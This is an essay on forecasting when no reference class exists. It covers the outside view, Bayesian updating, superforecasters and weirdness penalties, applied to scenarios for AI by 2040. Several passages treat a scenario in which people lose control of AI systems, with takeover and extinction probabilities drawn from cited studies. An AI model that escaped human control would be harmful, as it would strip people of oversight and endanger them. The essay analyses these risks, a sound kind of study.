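# Forecasting when every scenario lacks a base rate

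## What a forecaster loses without a base rate

Forecasting means estimating how likely something is before anyone can know whether it will happen. Forecasters usually start with earlier cases of the same kind, called the reference class, and count how often each outcome followed. The share of those cases that ended in a particular way is the base rate. Forecasters then ask how the current case differs. For some questions nobody can find a reference class, because nothing similar has happened. Among these, people argue most about the future of artificial intelligence (AI).

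### The usual method

In 2004 a company owned by the city of Edinburgh was planning a second tram line. It estimated the cost at about £320 million, which included a base estimate of £255 million and another 25% for contingencies and over-optimism. The engineering firm Ove Arup, which reviewed the plan for a committee of the Scottish Parliament, thought the estimate looked rigorous. But Arup also had figures showing that half of earlier rail projects had overrun their budgets by more than 40%, and one in five by more than 57%. Arup applied those percentages to the £255 million. For an even chance of staying within budget, the budget had to be £357 million, and for a four-in-five chance it had to be £400 million.

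Taking the base rate was the first step, and adjusting for the details was the second. The UK Department for Transport, which had issued the percentages, allowed a smaller addition where promoters had strong evidence of better risk control, but Arup found no such evidence. The department meant its percentages for projects at the moment of the decision to build, and the tram line had not reached that stage, so the overrun could well be larger. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) reports that this was the first practical use of the percentages, which he had worked out for the department with the consultancy Cowi.

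The promoter had taken an inside view, a forecast that starts from the details and causes of the case at hand. Arup took an outside view, which starts from a reference class. The distinction goes back to the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977), whose report *Intuitive Prediction* appeared as a paper in 1979. They called the two approaches "internal" and "external", and explained why buildings planned with the internal one tend to finish late. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather is good enough to work in. Each mishap is unlikely, but with ten independent mishaps at 5% each, the chance of at least one is 40%. Planners imagine the work going smoothly and add a little extra time. A reference class of finished buildings already includes the effects of mishaps, even those no planner would have thought to list.

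In the 1970s, Kahneman led a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum on judgement and decision making. As he tells it in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the members guessed that they needed between one and a half and two and a half more years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how other such teams had fared from the same point. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. A few minutes earlier, he had made one of the optimistic guesses himself, without connecting it to what he knew about those teams. The curriculum took eight years. Kahneman calls the closeness of that match a fluke, and his case for the outside view is only that a well-chosen reference class tells a forecaster roughly what size of answer to expect. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) uses the terms inside and outside view to describe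 the general pattern, in which decision makers treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a planning procedure in which the planner chooses a class of past projects, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in it. He had ample data on past projects. Costs had exceeded forecasts by an average of 20.4% for roads, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 44.7% for rail projects, and forecasts had not improved in 70 years.

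How far should the details move a forecast away from the base rate? Kahneman and Tversky offered a formula:

estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the forecaster's predictions and what actually happens. Suppose an editor expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, while novels of its type average 4,000. Given two manuscripts, the editor can pick the better seller 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky convert that into a rough value for ρ by doubling 0.8 and subtracting one, which gives 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. An editor with no skill has a ρ of zero and should predict 4,000 for every book.

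Without a reference class, a forecaster has neither the class average nor a record from which to work out ρ, and is left with only the hunch of 12,000.

The forecaster also loses a sense of how wrong the hunch might be. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains the true figure, the figure should fall outside it 2% of the time. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, it typically fell outside more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were an exception, which Kahneman and Tversky thought was because the same patterns recur and the forecasters learn the result the next day. They described some other problems as "essentially unique", such as predicting the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of a cure for leukemia. They wrote that an expert has only the details of the case to go on in such problems, and they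 expected overconfidence to be worst under those conditions.

### Priors and evidence

A forecaster without a base rate can still have a prior, which is the probability the forecaster gives a scenario before counting the evidence under discussion. Kahneman and Tversky distinguished the two terms, which people often use interchangeably. They treated a base rate as a kind of data and a prior as the starting point for reasoning. A base rate makes a good prior, but a theory or a trend sometimes does too, and a guess will serve if there is nothing better. Beck, in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, adds that base rates themselves differ in quality. If 5% of a population has red hair, a person drawn at random has a 5% chance of having it. If North Korea had tested a long-range missile in 5% of past years, 5% would be a sensible starting point for next year, but missile tests depend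 on political decisions rather than random draws.

Bayes' rule says how evidence should change a prior. It is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is under one scenario than under another. Yudkowsky (2016) gives a medical example in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*. A population has one sick person for every four healthy ones, so the prior odds of sickness are 1:4. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, which makes the likelihood ratio 3. A positive result raises the odds to 3:4, so three of every seven people who test positive are sick, or about 43%.

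If nobody knows how common the disease is, a positive result still triples the odds, but a doctor who starts at 1:1 ends at 75% and a doctor who starts at 1:99 ends at about 3%. Both have done the arithmetic correctly. They would soon agree on a starting point if they could count patients, but without a count they need more evidence. After five independent positive results, the first doctor is at 99.6% and the second at 71%, which is close enough for most purposes, but forecasters rarely have five independent tests for a question about the distant future.

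### Where superforecasters earned their record

Superforecasters have the best measured record in forecasting world events. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran tournaments in which university teams competed to forecast hundreds of events. It scored each forecast by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, and the lowest total wins.

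The Good Judgment Project won, and each year it put the top 2% of its forecasters, called superforecasters, in teams together. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) recall in *Forecasting Tournaments* that some of the experts they consulted expected this to fail because these forecasters had been lucky and would soon drift back towards the average. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) found in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that the superforecasters instead stayed accurate year after year, over hundreds of questions.

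Some of the questions concerned the price of oil or clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea. Another, given in *Compromising improves forecasting*, a later analysis of the same data, was whether Joseph Kabila would still be president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo on 31 January 2012. The answers typically arrived within 12 months, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, so IARPA could score the forecasts.

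Kabila's losing office would be a unique event in a sense, as Mellers and colleagues say, but a forecaster can count how often sitting presidents lose office within a few months. The project trained its forecasters to consider several reference classes before they looked at the specifics. The tournaments are therefore strong evidence of skill at finding and adjusting a base rate on questions that resolve quickly, but weaker evidence about questions that have no base rate.

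### One answer without a base rate, or all of them

Many questions lack a base rate for only one of their answers. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a chapter from a forecasting course, lists California's secession from the United States among events that had never happened. Forecasters can still use the long record of years in which California stayed. Since the two probabilities must add up to 100%, a good estimate for staying also gives an estimate for leaving. The ordinary answer is the default, and a forecaster needs evidence to expect the unusual one.

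A question is harder to forecast when every answer lacks a base rate, because no answer can serve as the default. Even "things go on much as before" cannot, because the conditions that kept things as they were have changed or may soon change.

Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster, describes two ways to forecast without a base rate. A forecaster can reason forward from causes, as pedestrians do when they see a car coming, without consulting accident statistics. Or the forecaster can compare the event with more routine ones that partly resemble it. De Neufville recommends both but trusts neither very far, and two of his examples show why. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, its designers worried that the heat might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. They correctly calculated that it would not. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, designers calculated the yield of a new bomb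 but left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The explosion was two and a half times as large as they expected, and the fallout reached the people of the Marshall Islands. In both cases, competent physicists were reasoning from causes about something new, and they could not learn from a record of earlier first tests how often such calculations go wrong.

### AI in 2040

A question about AI shows what happens when the trouble reaches every answer at once. What will AI have done to the world by 2040? Five answers cover the ground:

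- **Stall.** AI systems stop improving much, and people go on using them for useful but narrow purposes.
- **Gradual spread.** AI changes work and daily life a great deal, at roughly the pace of earlier technologies.
- **Rapid change with people in control.** AI transforms the world within years, and people still decide what happens.
- **Rapid change with people not in control.** The transformation is as fast, but people can no longer direct the AI systems or stop them.
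- **None of these.**

Governments plan with similar lists. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has five scenarios, in which AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

A stall in AI progress is possible and sounds like the safest bet, but a forecaster cannot estimate its probability by counting earlier stalls. There are partial precedents, since AI research slumped in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and plenty of other technologies have levelled off, but a stall now would begin under unusual conditions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred.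 AI also helps to develop AI, and some experts expect this to cause an explosion of capabilities, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The nearest earlier case may be the computer, which engineers used to design better computers, and computers kept improving for decades.

Gradual spread has the best precedents, especially electricity, but there are few of them. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, about AI's effect in 2040, using a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI would rank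 with electricity, 24% that it would rank with agriculture and 11% that it would rank with the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%. The scale measures the size of the effect but not speed or control, so these figures do not translate into probabilities for the five answers. Still, both groups put about two-thirds of their probability on levels with only a handful of past cases or a single one. In all of those cases, people had to work out for themselves what to do with the new thing. If AI systems can do part of that work, the decades that electricity took to spread may be a poor guide to how long AI will take.

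The record for rapid change is even thinner. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicts that the impact of superhuman AI over a decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution, which happened only once and took generations. There is no record at all for whether people would stay in control, because no society has lived alongside machines that were better than people at most mental work. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which shares several authors with *AI 2027*, describes a managed path in which countries delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. It predicts that the present race between companies would instead end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Extinction belongs under the fourth answer, and concentration of power could belong under the third if the few who hold the power are people.

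The last answer cannot have a reference class, because nobody has said what it contains.

A forecaster facing this question first searches properly for a base rate and decides what the strangeness of an answer proves. The forecaster then lists the scenarios, assigns them starting probabilities, makes estimates from the parts of the question that do have a historical record, and updates as evidence arrives. Finally, the forecaster weighs the views of others who disagree and chooses what to do.

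## Checking whether a base rate can be found

People often say that their case has no precedent, and often they have not looked very hard for one. A forecaster should test that claim before giving up on base rates.

### Projects that only seemed unique

In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) studied uniqueness bias among people who run IT projects, defining it as the tendency of planners and managers to see their decisions as one of a kind. They asked 365 organisations for records of finished projects, and 34 had suitable data and agreed to share it. They then interviewed the leaders of 219 projects and asked them to rate, from one to ten, how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore difficult to compare with others.

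Fifty-nine projects, or 27%, scored seven or more. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues compared these 59 with more than 6,000 other projects and found that in every case the same organisation or industry had already done something similar. Five of the 59 were banks' projects to comply with regulations. Each bank had run similar projects before, and every other bank under the same regulator was working on the same rules at the time. A manager at a logistics company gave a ten to installing a standard warehouse package in the Czech Republic. The company had installed the package at nearly 1,000 other sites, but never in that country.

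Higher scores also went with larger cost overruns. The overrun grew by about five percentage points with each extra point among the 167 projects with usable cost data. The risk of an overrun of 76% or more, estimated from a fitted curve, rose from 1% at the bottom of the scale to 37% at the top. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no such link with delays or missing benefits, though they had less data on both. They interviewed the leaders after the projects had ended, so some leaders may have called a project unique because it had gone badly. They think this is unlikely to be the main explanation but concede that their statistics cannot rule it out.

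The evidence that managers exaggerate how unique their projects are is better than the evidence that exaggerating costs money. Even the first finding is limited, because companies run so many IT projects that a predecessor is easy to find, and the researchers themselves judged what counted as similar. They also argue that truly unique projects hardly exist. They say even the Moon landing wasn't unique, because NASA's leaders insisted that hundreds of earlier spaceflights had already supplied the basic knowledge. That fairly describes the engineering, but it is less clear that this knowledge would have helped anyone estimate the probability of success.

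A reference class can provide a lower bound even for a project outside it. Flyvbjerg missed this in 2004, when a Swedish official asked him what it would cost to dismantle the country's nuclear power plants and store the waste, work that would take decades and in part centuries. No country had yet carried out a planned programme of that kind, so Flyvbjerg said he had no data and could not help. But the official had noticed that his consultants put the risk of a cost overrun below the risk Flyvbjerg had measured for ordinary roads and railways, which made no sense for a longer and less familiar job. The official proposed using the transport figures as a minimum, collecting money from the nuclear industry on that basis, and adjusting the payments later. Sweden adopted the approach.

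### Greece and the euro

In 2015 Greece appeared close to leaving the euro, which no country had ever done. Philip Tetlock, who ran the Good Judgment Project with Barbara Mellers, cites the standoff between Greece and its creditors as an event that seemed unique but for which superforecasters still looked for comparisons. Yet a chapter he wrote with Mellers and colleagues mentions a Greek exit while discussing how to state beliefs about events with no reference class. Both descriptions are defensible, because whether a reference class exists depends on how broadly the forecaster defines it.

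No country had left the euro, but many had left other shared currencies. The World Economic Forum's *7 things to watch for if Greece leaves the euro* (2015) cites the consultancy Oxford Economics, which counted more than 70 currency union break-ups since 1945. An article on the economics site VoxEU also puts exits at about one a year since the war, but adds that many followed a country's independence. It lists five cases closer to Greece's situation, between 1982 and 2002, in which a government in a deep economic crisis forced people to convert their foreign-currency deposits into local money. Two of these were in Argentina. Greece itself had lost its place in an earlier European monetary union in 1908 because of its debts, as Chu recalls in *The original Grexit*.

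These counts are not yet base rates, because a forecaster who wants the chance of an exit also needs to count the countries that stayed. A list of exits alone helps to predict what happens after an exit, which is how the World Economic Forum used it. If 50 countries shared a currency in a typical year and one left each year, the base rate would be 2% a year. Leaving out newly independent countries would lower the figure, and keeping only members in a debt crisis would probably raise it. Greece stayed in the euro, which a forecaster would have expected if the chance of exit was 2% and would not have found very surprising if it was 30%.

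Much political forecasting has to be done without a base rate. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* points out that psychiatrists can draw on records of thousands of patients, but there was only one Syrian civil war, which analysts can at most compare with earlier civil wars.

### One event belongs to many classes

The reference class problem is the difficulty of choosing which class of cases to take a base rate from. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn imagined that nine out of ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. These rates lead to opposite conclusions about whether an Englishman with tuberculosis should go. Hans Reichenbach, who thought of probabilities as frequencies, advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But narrowing a class removes cases, and a class narrow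 enough to fit perfectly contains only the event itself. In 2007 Alan Hájek argued that the problem also affects people who do not think of probabilities as frequencies. In his view, the basic kind of probability is conditional, so the man has one chance of benefiting as an Englishman and another as a person with tuberculosis, but no single chance that holds regardless of how he is described.

Having several possible reference classes often does little harm. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* asks whether, as of November 2021, Joe Biden would still be US president three years later. Presidents had completed 49 of 58 terms, or 84%. Among terms that had already lasted as long as Biden's, the share was 49 of 53, or 92%. Death rates for men his age gave about an 85% chance of survival. A forecaster could use any of these figures, or average them, and get nearly the same estimate.

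The same exercise for AI turns out very differently. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outdoes people across the whole range of mental work. He wanted a starting point for the chance that it would cause human extinction. For the first 50 years after its arrival, his classes gave these figures:

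| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other suggested causes of extinction, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Harm from AI systems so far, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and medicines | almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
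| Extinctions after a more capable species arrives | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. The spread inside a single class can be just as wide. About half of all species of large animals died out soon after humans reached them, so if the class is "arrivals of humans", the rate is 50%. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions that the other seven had caused. With the same facts about the animals, the rate falls to 6.25% if the class is "arrivals of a great ape", and to 0.11% if it is "arrivals of a primate", of which there are about 450 species.

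Averaging the classes does not settle the matter either, because the result depends on the method. Freitas-Groff got about 3.8% with an ordinary weighted average and about 0.03% with a geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low estimates much more influence. Both are respectable ways to pool estimates, but their results differ by a factor of more than 100. He summarizes that different readings of the classes support any probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070.

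Extinction is only one of the ways people could lose control by 2040, so Freitas-Groff's estimates for takeover are closer to the fourth answer in the 2040 question. He estimated that AGI would control between 5% and 60% of humanity's present resources, partly by looking at how much governments and companies control now. This share is not the probability that people lose control, because AI systems could manage half the economy under human direction or a tenth of it without human direction.

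A forecaster could also start from large disasters of any kind. Since 1500, 11 events have each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which implies about a 2% chance each year. For disasters that kill 10%, the chance is about 0.2% a year. If those rates held until the end of 2040, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about 25% for the smaller size and 3% for the larger. All 11 were wars, famines or epidemics, and no new technology has directly caused one. A forecaster who classes AI as a new technology will therefore start far below those figures, but one who compares it to germs, because AI systems can also copy themselves and adapt, may start above them.

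### Reference class tennis

When two people disagree about the future of AI, each can usually find a reference class that supports what they already thought. The economist Robin Hanson starts from the growth of the human economy. He estimates that it doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth therefore sped up roughly 250-fold at the first transition and 60-fold at the second. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. For the 2040 question, this class suggests that rapid change has precedents, but it doesn't help predict whether people would stay in control. An opponent can reply that AI belongs with electricity and the computer, neither of which sped up growth by anything like 60-fold, and conclude that gradual spread is the normal outcome.

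Yudkowsky calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". He objects that the participants rely on different intuitions about which similarities matter, and that counting cases cannot show whose intuition is right (quoted in Kokotajlo 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). The outside view works for planning Christmas shopping because this year's shopping resembles last year's in everything that affects how long it takes. Yudkowsky thinks forecasters have to reason about causes when nobody can say which past cases are similar. In many settings, he thinks, the outside view "simply can't compete with a good theory". Applied to Hanson's class, the objection is that farming and industry sped up growth for different reasons, and that two past jumps in growth do not show whether AI will produce a third.

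Hanson's approach still has a good defence. A theory about a new kind of machine has no record of success, and people who reason from the details of a case are reliably too confident. Two rough precedents may be a weak guide, but they happened, and Hanson could use them without guessing how AI systems would be designed.

Freitas-Groff thinks the complaint about reference class tennis is informative but doesn't make reference classes useless. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the spread between them can still give a reasonable range. Comparing them also shows where a conclusion comes from. In his collection, the people who worry most about extinction have to rely on what humans did to other animals. This helpfully narrows a dispute about AI in general to one about whether AI resembles a new species. But his own counts also rely on theory. He expected AGI to act faster than early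 humans did, so he used estimates of computing power to convert 50 years of AGI into a longer stretch of human history. The 6.7% figure depends on that conversion, which is an inside view.

In forecasting tournaments, the Good Judgment Project asked forecasters it had trained to tag their explanations with the principles they had used. Only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better accuracy. Kokotajlo suggests that this may be because questions with a good comparison class are easier. He still concluded in 2019 that people who forecast AI should use the outside view far more than comes naturally to them.

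Two years later Kokotajlo, who went on to co-write *AI 2027*, proposed that people stop using the term "outside view". By then people used it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several models, correcting for a known bias, and dismissing a claim because it sounded strange. The evidence from Kahneman and Tetlock supports counting outcomes in a class of similar cases, but it does not automatically support these other methods, some of which may be good and some bad. Kokotajlo wanted forecasters to name the method they had actually used. One could defend the shared term on the grounds that all these methods restrain a forecaster who is too attached to a detailed story, but a forecast is easier to question when its method is named. It is hard to argue with "the outside view says this will not happen", but if a forecaster says "I counted electricity and the computer", a reader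 can ask why they chose those two.

### When to stop looking

A reference class deserves weight if the causes that produced the outcome in past cases are also at work in the new one. Earlier railways were clearly a suitable class for the Edinburgh tram, because its planners faced the same kinds of mishap and the same temptation to be optimistic. The class of species is harder to judge, because humans wiped out other animals mainly by hunting them and taking over their habitat, which an AI system might have no reason to do. Freitas-Groff answers that hunting and taking habitat are instances of a more general cause, a newcomer using its surroundings without regard for its neighbours. He also notes, against the comparison, that humans design AI systems, whereas mammoths had no part in designing humans.

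The forecaster should also write down the rule for what belongs in the class before looking at the outcomes. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* describes a 2016 article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the US presidency. Its author placed Trump in a class of candidates who are good at getting media attention but "could never be president", and found that no member had ever won, which the definition already guaranteed. A class of earlier inventions that seemed threatening has a milder form of this problem, because somebody has to decide today which inventions seemed threatening at the time. A good check is whether a second person, given only the written rule, would draw up much the same list.

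Finally, a small change in the boundary of the class should not change the answer much, and it didn't for Biden's chances. Where neighbouring classes disagree, more data can sometimes show which to use. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) compared IT projects with 22 other types and found that IT had a higher cost risk than any of them. A planner who used railway figures to budget for a new computer system would therefore set aside too little, but there are enough past IT projects to use their figures instead. More data can't show whether apes or primates are the right comparison for AI, because that would take several past arrivals of superhuman AI.

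A forecaster can conclude that no usable base rate exists after searching outside the subject's own field and finding no suitable reference class. In practice, either the classes with the right causes contain only one or two cases, or several defensible classes give such different rates that the choice of class determines the forecast. How much difference is acceptable depends on the decision. The difference between 84% and 92% rarely matters, but a government might ignore a 0.005% risk, while a 6.7% risk would dominate its plans. Even when the question as a whole has no usable base rate, a distant class may still provide a bound, as transport did for Sweden, and some parts of the scenario may have their own base rates.

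The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw this conclusion about extinction from AI, but it also applies to the other outcomes in the 2040 question. A stall has precedents in the earlier slumps in AI research, and gradual spread has one in electricity, but these are too few and too unlike the present case to give a rate. Hanson's class has two precedents for rapid change. For a loss of control, the class of species includes many extinctions, but only one species has caused them on a large scale.

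## When weirdness counts against a scenario

A scenario's weirdness is how little it resembles past experience. In ordinary life, weirdness is a fair clue that a scenario is unlikely, since most of what happens resembles something that happened before. A forecaster who can't find a base rate may be tempted to rely on how weird each scenario sounds, but weirdness can favour one scenario over another only if one is weirder than the other.

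### How a penalty cancels

Suppose a forecaster gives equal weights to three answers to the 2040 question: gradual spread, rapid change with people in control, and rapid change with people not in control. The forecaster then decides that both kinds of rapid change sound like science fiction and cuts each of their weights to a hundredth. The weights are now 1 : 0.01 : 0.01, so gradual spread has a probability of 1/1.02, or about 98%. If the forecaster then decides that gradual spread is just as weird and cuts its weight to a hundredth too, the weights are equal again and each scenario is back at one third.

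The general formula has the same form as Bayes' rule:

odds after the penalty = odds before × (penalty on A ÷ penalty on B)

When two scenarios are penalised equally for weirdness, the ratio of their penalties is 1 and their relative odds don't change, whether the penalty is a tenth or a millionth. Showing that every scenario is weird therefore removes a reason to doubt the strange ones without adding a reason to believe them. A forecaster who had good reasons to start at 8:1:1 in favour of gradual spread returns to those odds, which give gradual spread a probability of 80%.

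Penalties can also differ by less than a factor of 100:

| Penalty on gradual spread | Penalty on each kind of rapid change | Gradual spread | Each kind of rapid change |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/100 | 98% | 1% |
| 1/10 | 1/100 | 83% | 8% |
| 1/50 | 1/100 | 50% | 25% |
| 1/100 | 1/100 | 33% | 33% |

People who argue about whether AI scenarios are too weird to believe are therefore mostly arguing about whether any scenario on the list is ordinary, or at least clearly more ordinary than the rest.

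### Three views of the galaxy

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021) that weirdness doesn't count against a scenario about the very long run. He thinks there is a good chance that advanced AI will cause explosive productivity growth by 2100. The resulting civilisation could soon send out spacecraft to mine materials and build lasting settlements around other stars. Even at the speed of a fast present-day spacecraft, settlers would reach the far edge of the Milky Way in about 1.4 billion years, a short time compared with the universe's age of 13.8 billion years. People alive today would then be living at the very start of the brief period in which a nearly lifeless galaxy becomes populated. Karnofsky admits that this sounds like a delusion of grandeur on behalf of the whole planet, and that this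 kept him sceptical for years.

Someone who finds Karnofsky's view too wild might hold what he calls the "conservative" view, but that view also implies that people today live at an extraordinary moment. It accepts that people will settle the galaxy but expects this to take far longer, perhaps 500 years, or perhaps 100,000 if civilisations crumble and rise again. Even 100,000 years is less than a thousandth of one per cent of the age of the universe, so the difference between the two views is too small to draw on a timeline of the galaxy.

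The remaining alternative is the "skeptical" view that none of our descendants, including digital ones, will ever spread through the galaxy. Lasting settlements may be impossible, or people may never want them. Humanity may die out without leaving behind AI systems that could spread in its place. Aliens may be hiding and ready to stop us. Karnofsky gives these possibilities a combined probability of more than 50%. But he thinks anyone who calls them overwhelmingly likely must be wildly confident about the limits of technology or about the choices people will make over an immense time.

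Karnofsky then describes two situations that would not have been wild. We might have found ourselves in a crowded galaxy, reading histories of how our ancestors settled it, or in a world where space travel and computers looked impossible. Instead, space travel looks feasible but the galaxy looks empty. This puzzle is known as the Fermi paradox, and he favours the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare. Signs of intelligent life elsewhere would change his mind, because they would suggest that whatever stopped other species from spreading will stop us too.

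Karnofsky shows that nobody can safely dismiss galactic settlement for sounding absurd, but the penalties cancel completely only if every outcome is equally weird, which he doesn't show. The belief that people will settle the galaxy is wild because of what it describes, whereas the sceptical view is wild only if someone holds it with great confidence. "We never leave the solar system" is not a strange story in itself, and giving it a 60% chance is neither strange nor rash.

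### Growth that cannot continue

A second argument starts from a forecast most people accept, that the world economy will keep growing by a few per cent a year, as it has come to do over the past couple of centuries. Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* (2021) assumes a rate of 2%, which doubles the economy about every 35 years. After 8,200 years the economy would be 1.02⁸²⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁷⁰, times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

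Farming is more than 8,200 years old, so 8,200 years is not a long time even by the standards of human history. Karnofsky concludes that steady growth must give way to stagnation, collapse, or explosive growth that soon reaches physical limits. On a logarithmic scale, a graph of the economy that begins in 1950 looks like a straight line. If the same graph begins in 5000 BC, the line turns almost vertical near the end, and the period since 1950 takes up only a sliver of the graph.

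Some readers objected that people can keep creating more value from the same matter by finding better uses for it. Karnofsky discusses this objection in a follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, but his first essay already partly answers it. Fitting several present-day civilisations into each atom may be imaginable, but it would require a far greater transformation than any in history, so anyone who relies on it is still predicting an extraordinary future. In a forum discussion of *This Can't Go On*, the co-author of a paper on the subject adds that physics also limits how much value can grow, and that the problem arises even at growth rates far below 2%.

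The time scale is a better objection. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky reports that a common reaction was "Call me in a few thousand years". He answers that he tries to look at history as an observer billions of years old would, for whom the present rate of growth has only just begun. That explains why he finds the present remarkable, but it doesn't help much in forecasting what will happen by a particular date. At 2% annual growth, the world economy would be about a third larger at the end of 2040 than now, and there are enough atoms for that. If growth had to end at some point in the next 8,200 years and every year were equally likely, the chance of its ending by 2040 would be about one in 600.

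Karnofsky expects steady growth to break much sooner than the number of atoms in the galaxy would require, because of what AI might do. Whether living at such a special time should itself lower his estimate is a question about starting probabilities. He wants some people to keep planning for steady growth, but he objects that almost everyone does. The two essays make a strong case that the far future will be weird, but they leave gradual spread by 2040 nearly as ordinary as before.

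### Theories of consciousness

In the philosophy of mind, there is no ordinary option on any time scale. In *The Weirdness of the World*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends universal bizarreness, the thesis that every well-developed theory of consciousness, or of the basic structure of the cosmos, is bizarre. He also defends universal dubiety, the thesis that every such theory is dubious. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he explained that "bizarre" means strikingly contrary to common sense, and "dubious" means that reason does not compel us to accept one theory over all its competitors.

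Schwitzgebel's best-known example starts from materialism, the view that everything consists of matter, which most English-speaking philosophers find sensible. A materialist will probably agree that rabbits are conscious, and that intelligent aliens would be too if they behaved as we do. Schwitzgebel then imagines squid-like aliens whose brains are spread across a thousand detachable limbs. The limbs exchange light signals, so the animal still thinks as a single mind while parts of it hunt far away. If such a creature is conscious, a conscious being can be scattered in space. He argues that the United States has all the kinds of properties that materialists usually take as signs of consciousness. So the materialist must either accept that the United States probably has experiences of its own or give up something else that seemed just as obvious. People who abandon materialism face equally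 strange alternatives, such as the view that no material world exists outside minds.

Schwitzgebel's general evidence, from *Is Crazyism Obvious?* (2013), is his claim that no philosopher has ever built a thoroughly commonsensical theory of the mind. He thinks the best explanation is that common sense contradicts itself on the subject, so any consistent theory has to violate some of it. In *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind*, he concludes that common sense is a poor basis for choosing between the theories, and he recommends spreading one's confidence over a wide range of bizarre options. Philosophers become known for surprising theories, so their record may exaggerate how hard it is to build a commonsensical one, although many clever people have had a long time to find one.

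Forecasts about AI may suffer from a similar contradiction. Many people expect AI to keep improving quickly and most jobs to stay much as they are. Both can be true for a while, but they can stay true until 2040 only if something stops AI from becoming able to do those jobs or stops employers from using it. A forecaster who works out the details must give up one of the expectations or explain how both can be true, and the result will sound odd to somebody. But common sense about next year has been right many times, unlike common sense about consciousness, which nobody has ever been able to check.

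### How well absurdity predicts

Yudkowsky calls the habit of judging a claim by how silly it sounds the absurdity heuristic. He accepts that it often works, but not always. Things usually fall, so an object that rises sounds absurd, but someone who knows why things fall can calculate that a helium balloon will go up, and that calculation should override the impression of absurdity. The heuristic also fails when the surface features of life change over the period in question, as he thinks they do over fifty years. In 1913 the radio pioneer Lee de Forest faced a fraud accusation over shares he had sold, and his accusers cited his "absurd" statements that people would soon transmit the human voice across the Atlantic. Yudkowsky concludes that over the past few centuries people who cried "absurd" did worse than if they had said "I don't know".

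That verdict probably goes too far. People remember De Forest because he was right, but far more people have sold shares in seemingly impossible machines that never worked. A fair test would collect everything people called absurd at some date and count how much of it came true, and Yudkowsky offers no such count. He does treat physical law as a firm limit, since none of the twentieth century's surprises broke conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. A scenario deserves a severe penalty for violating a well-tested law and a smaller one for merely being unfamiliar.

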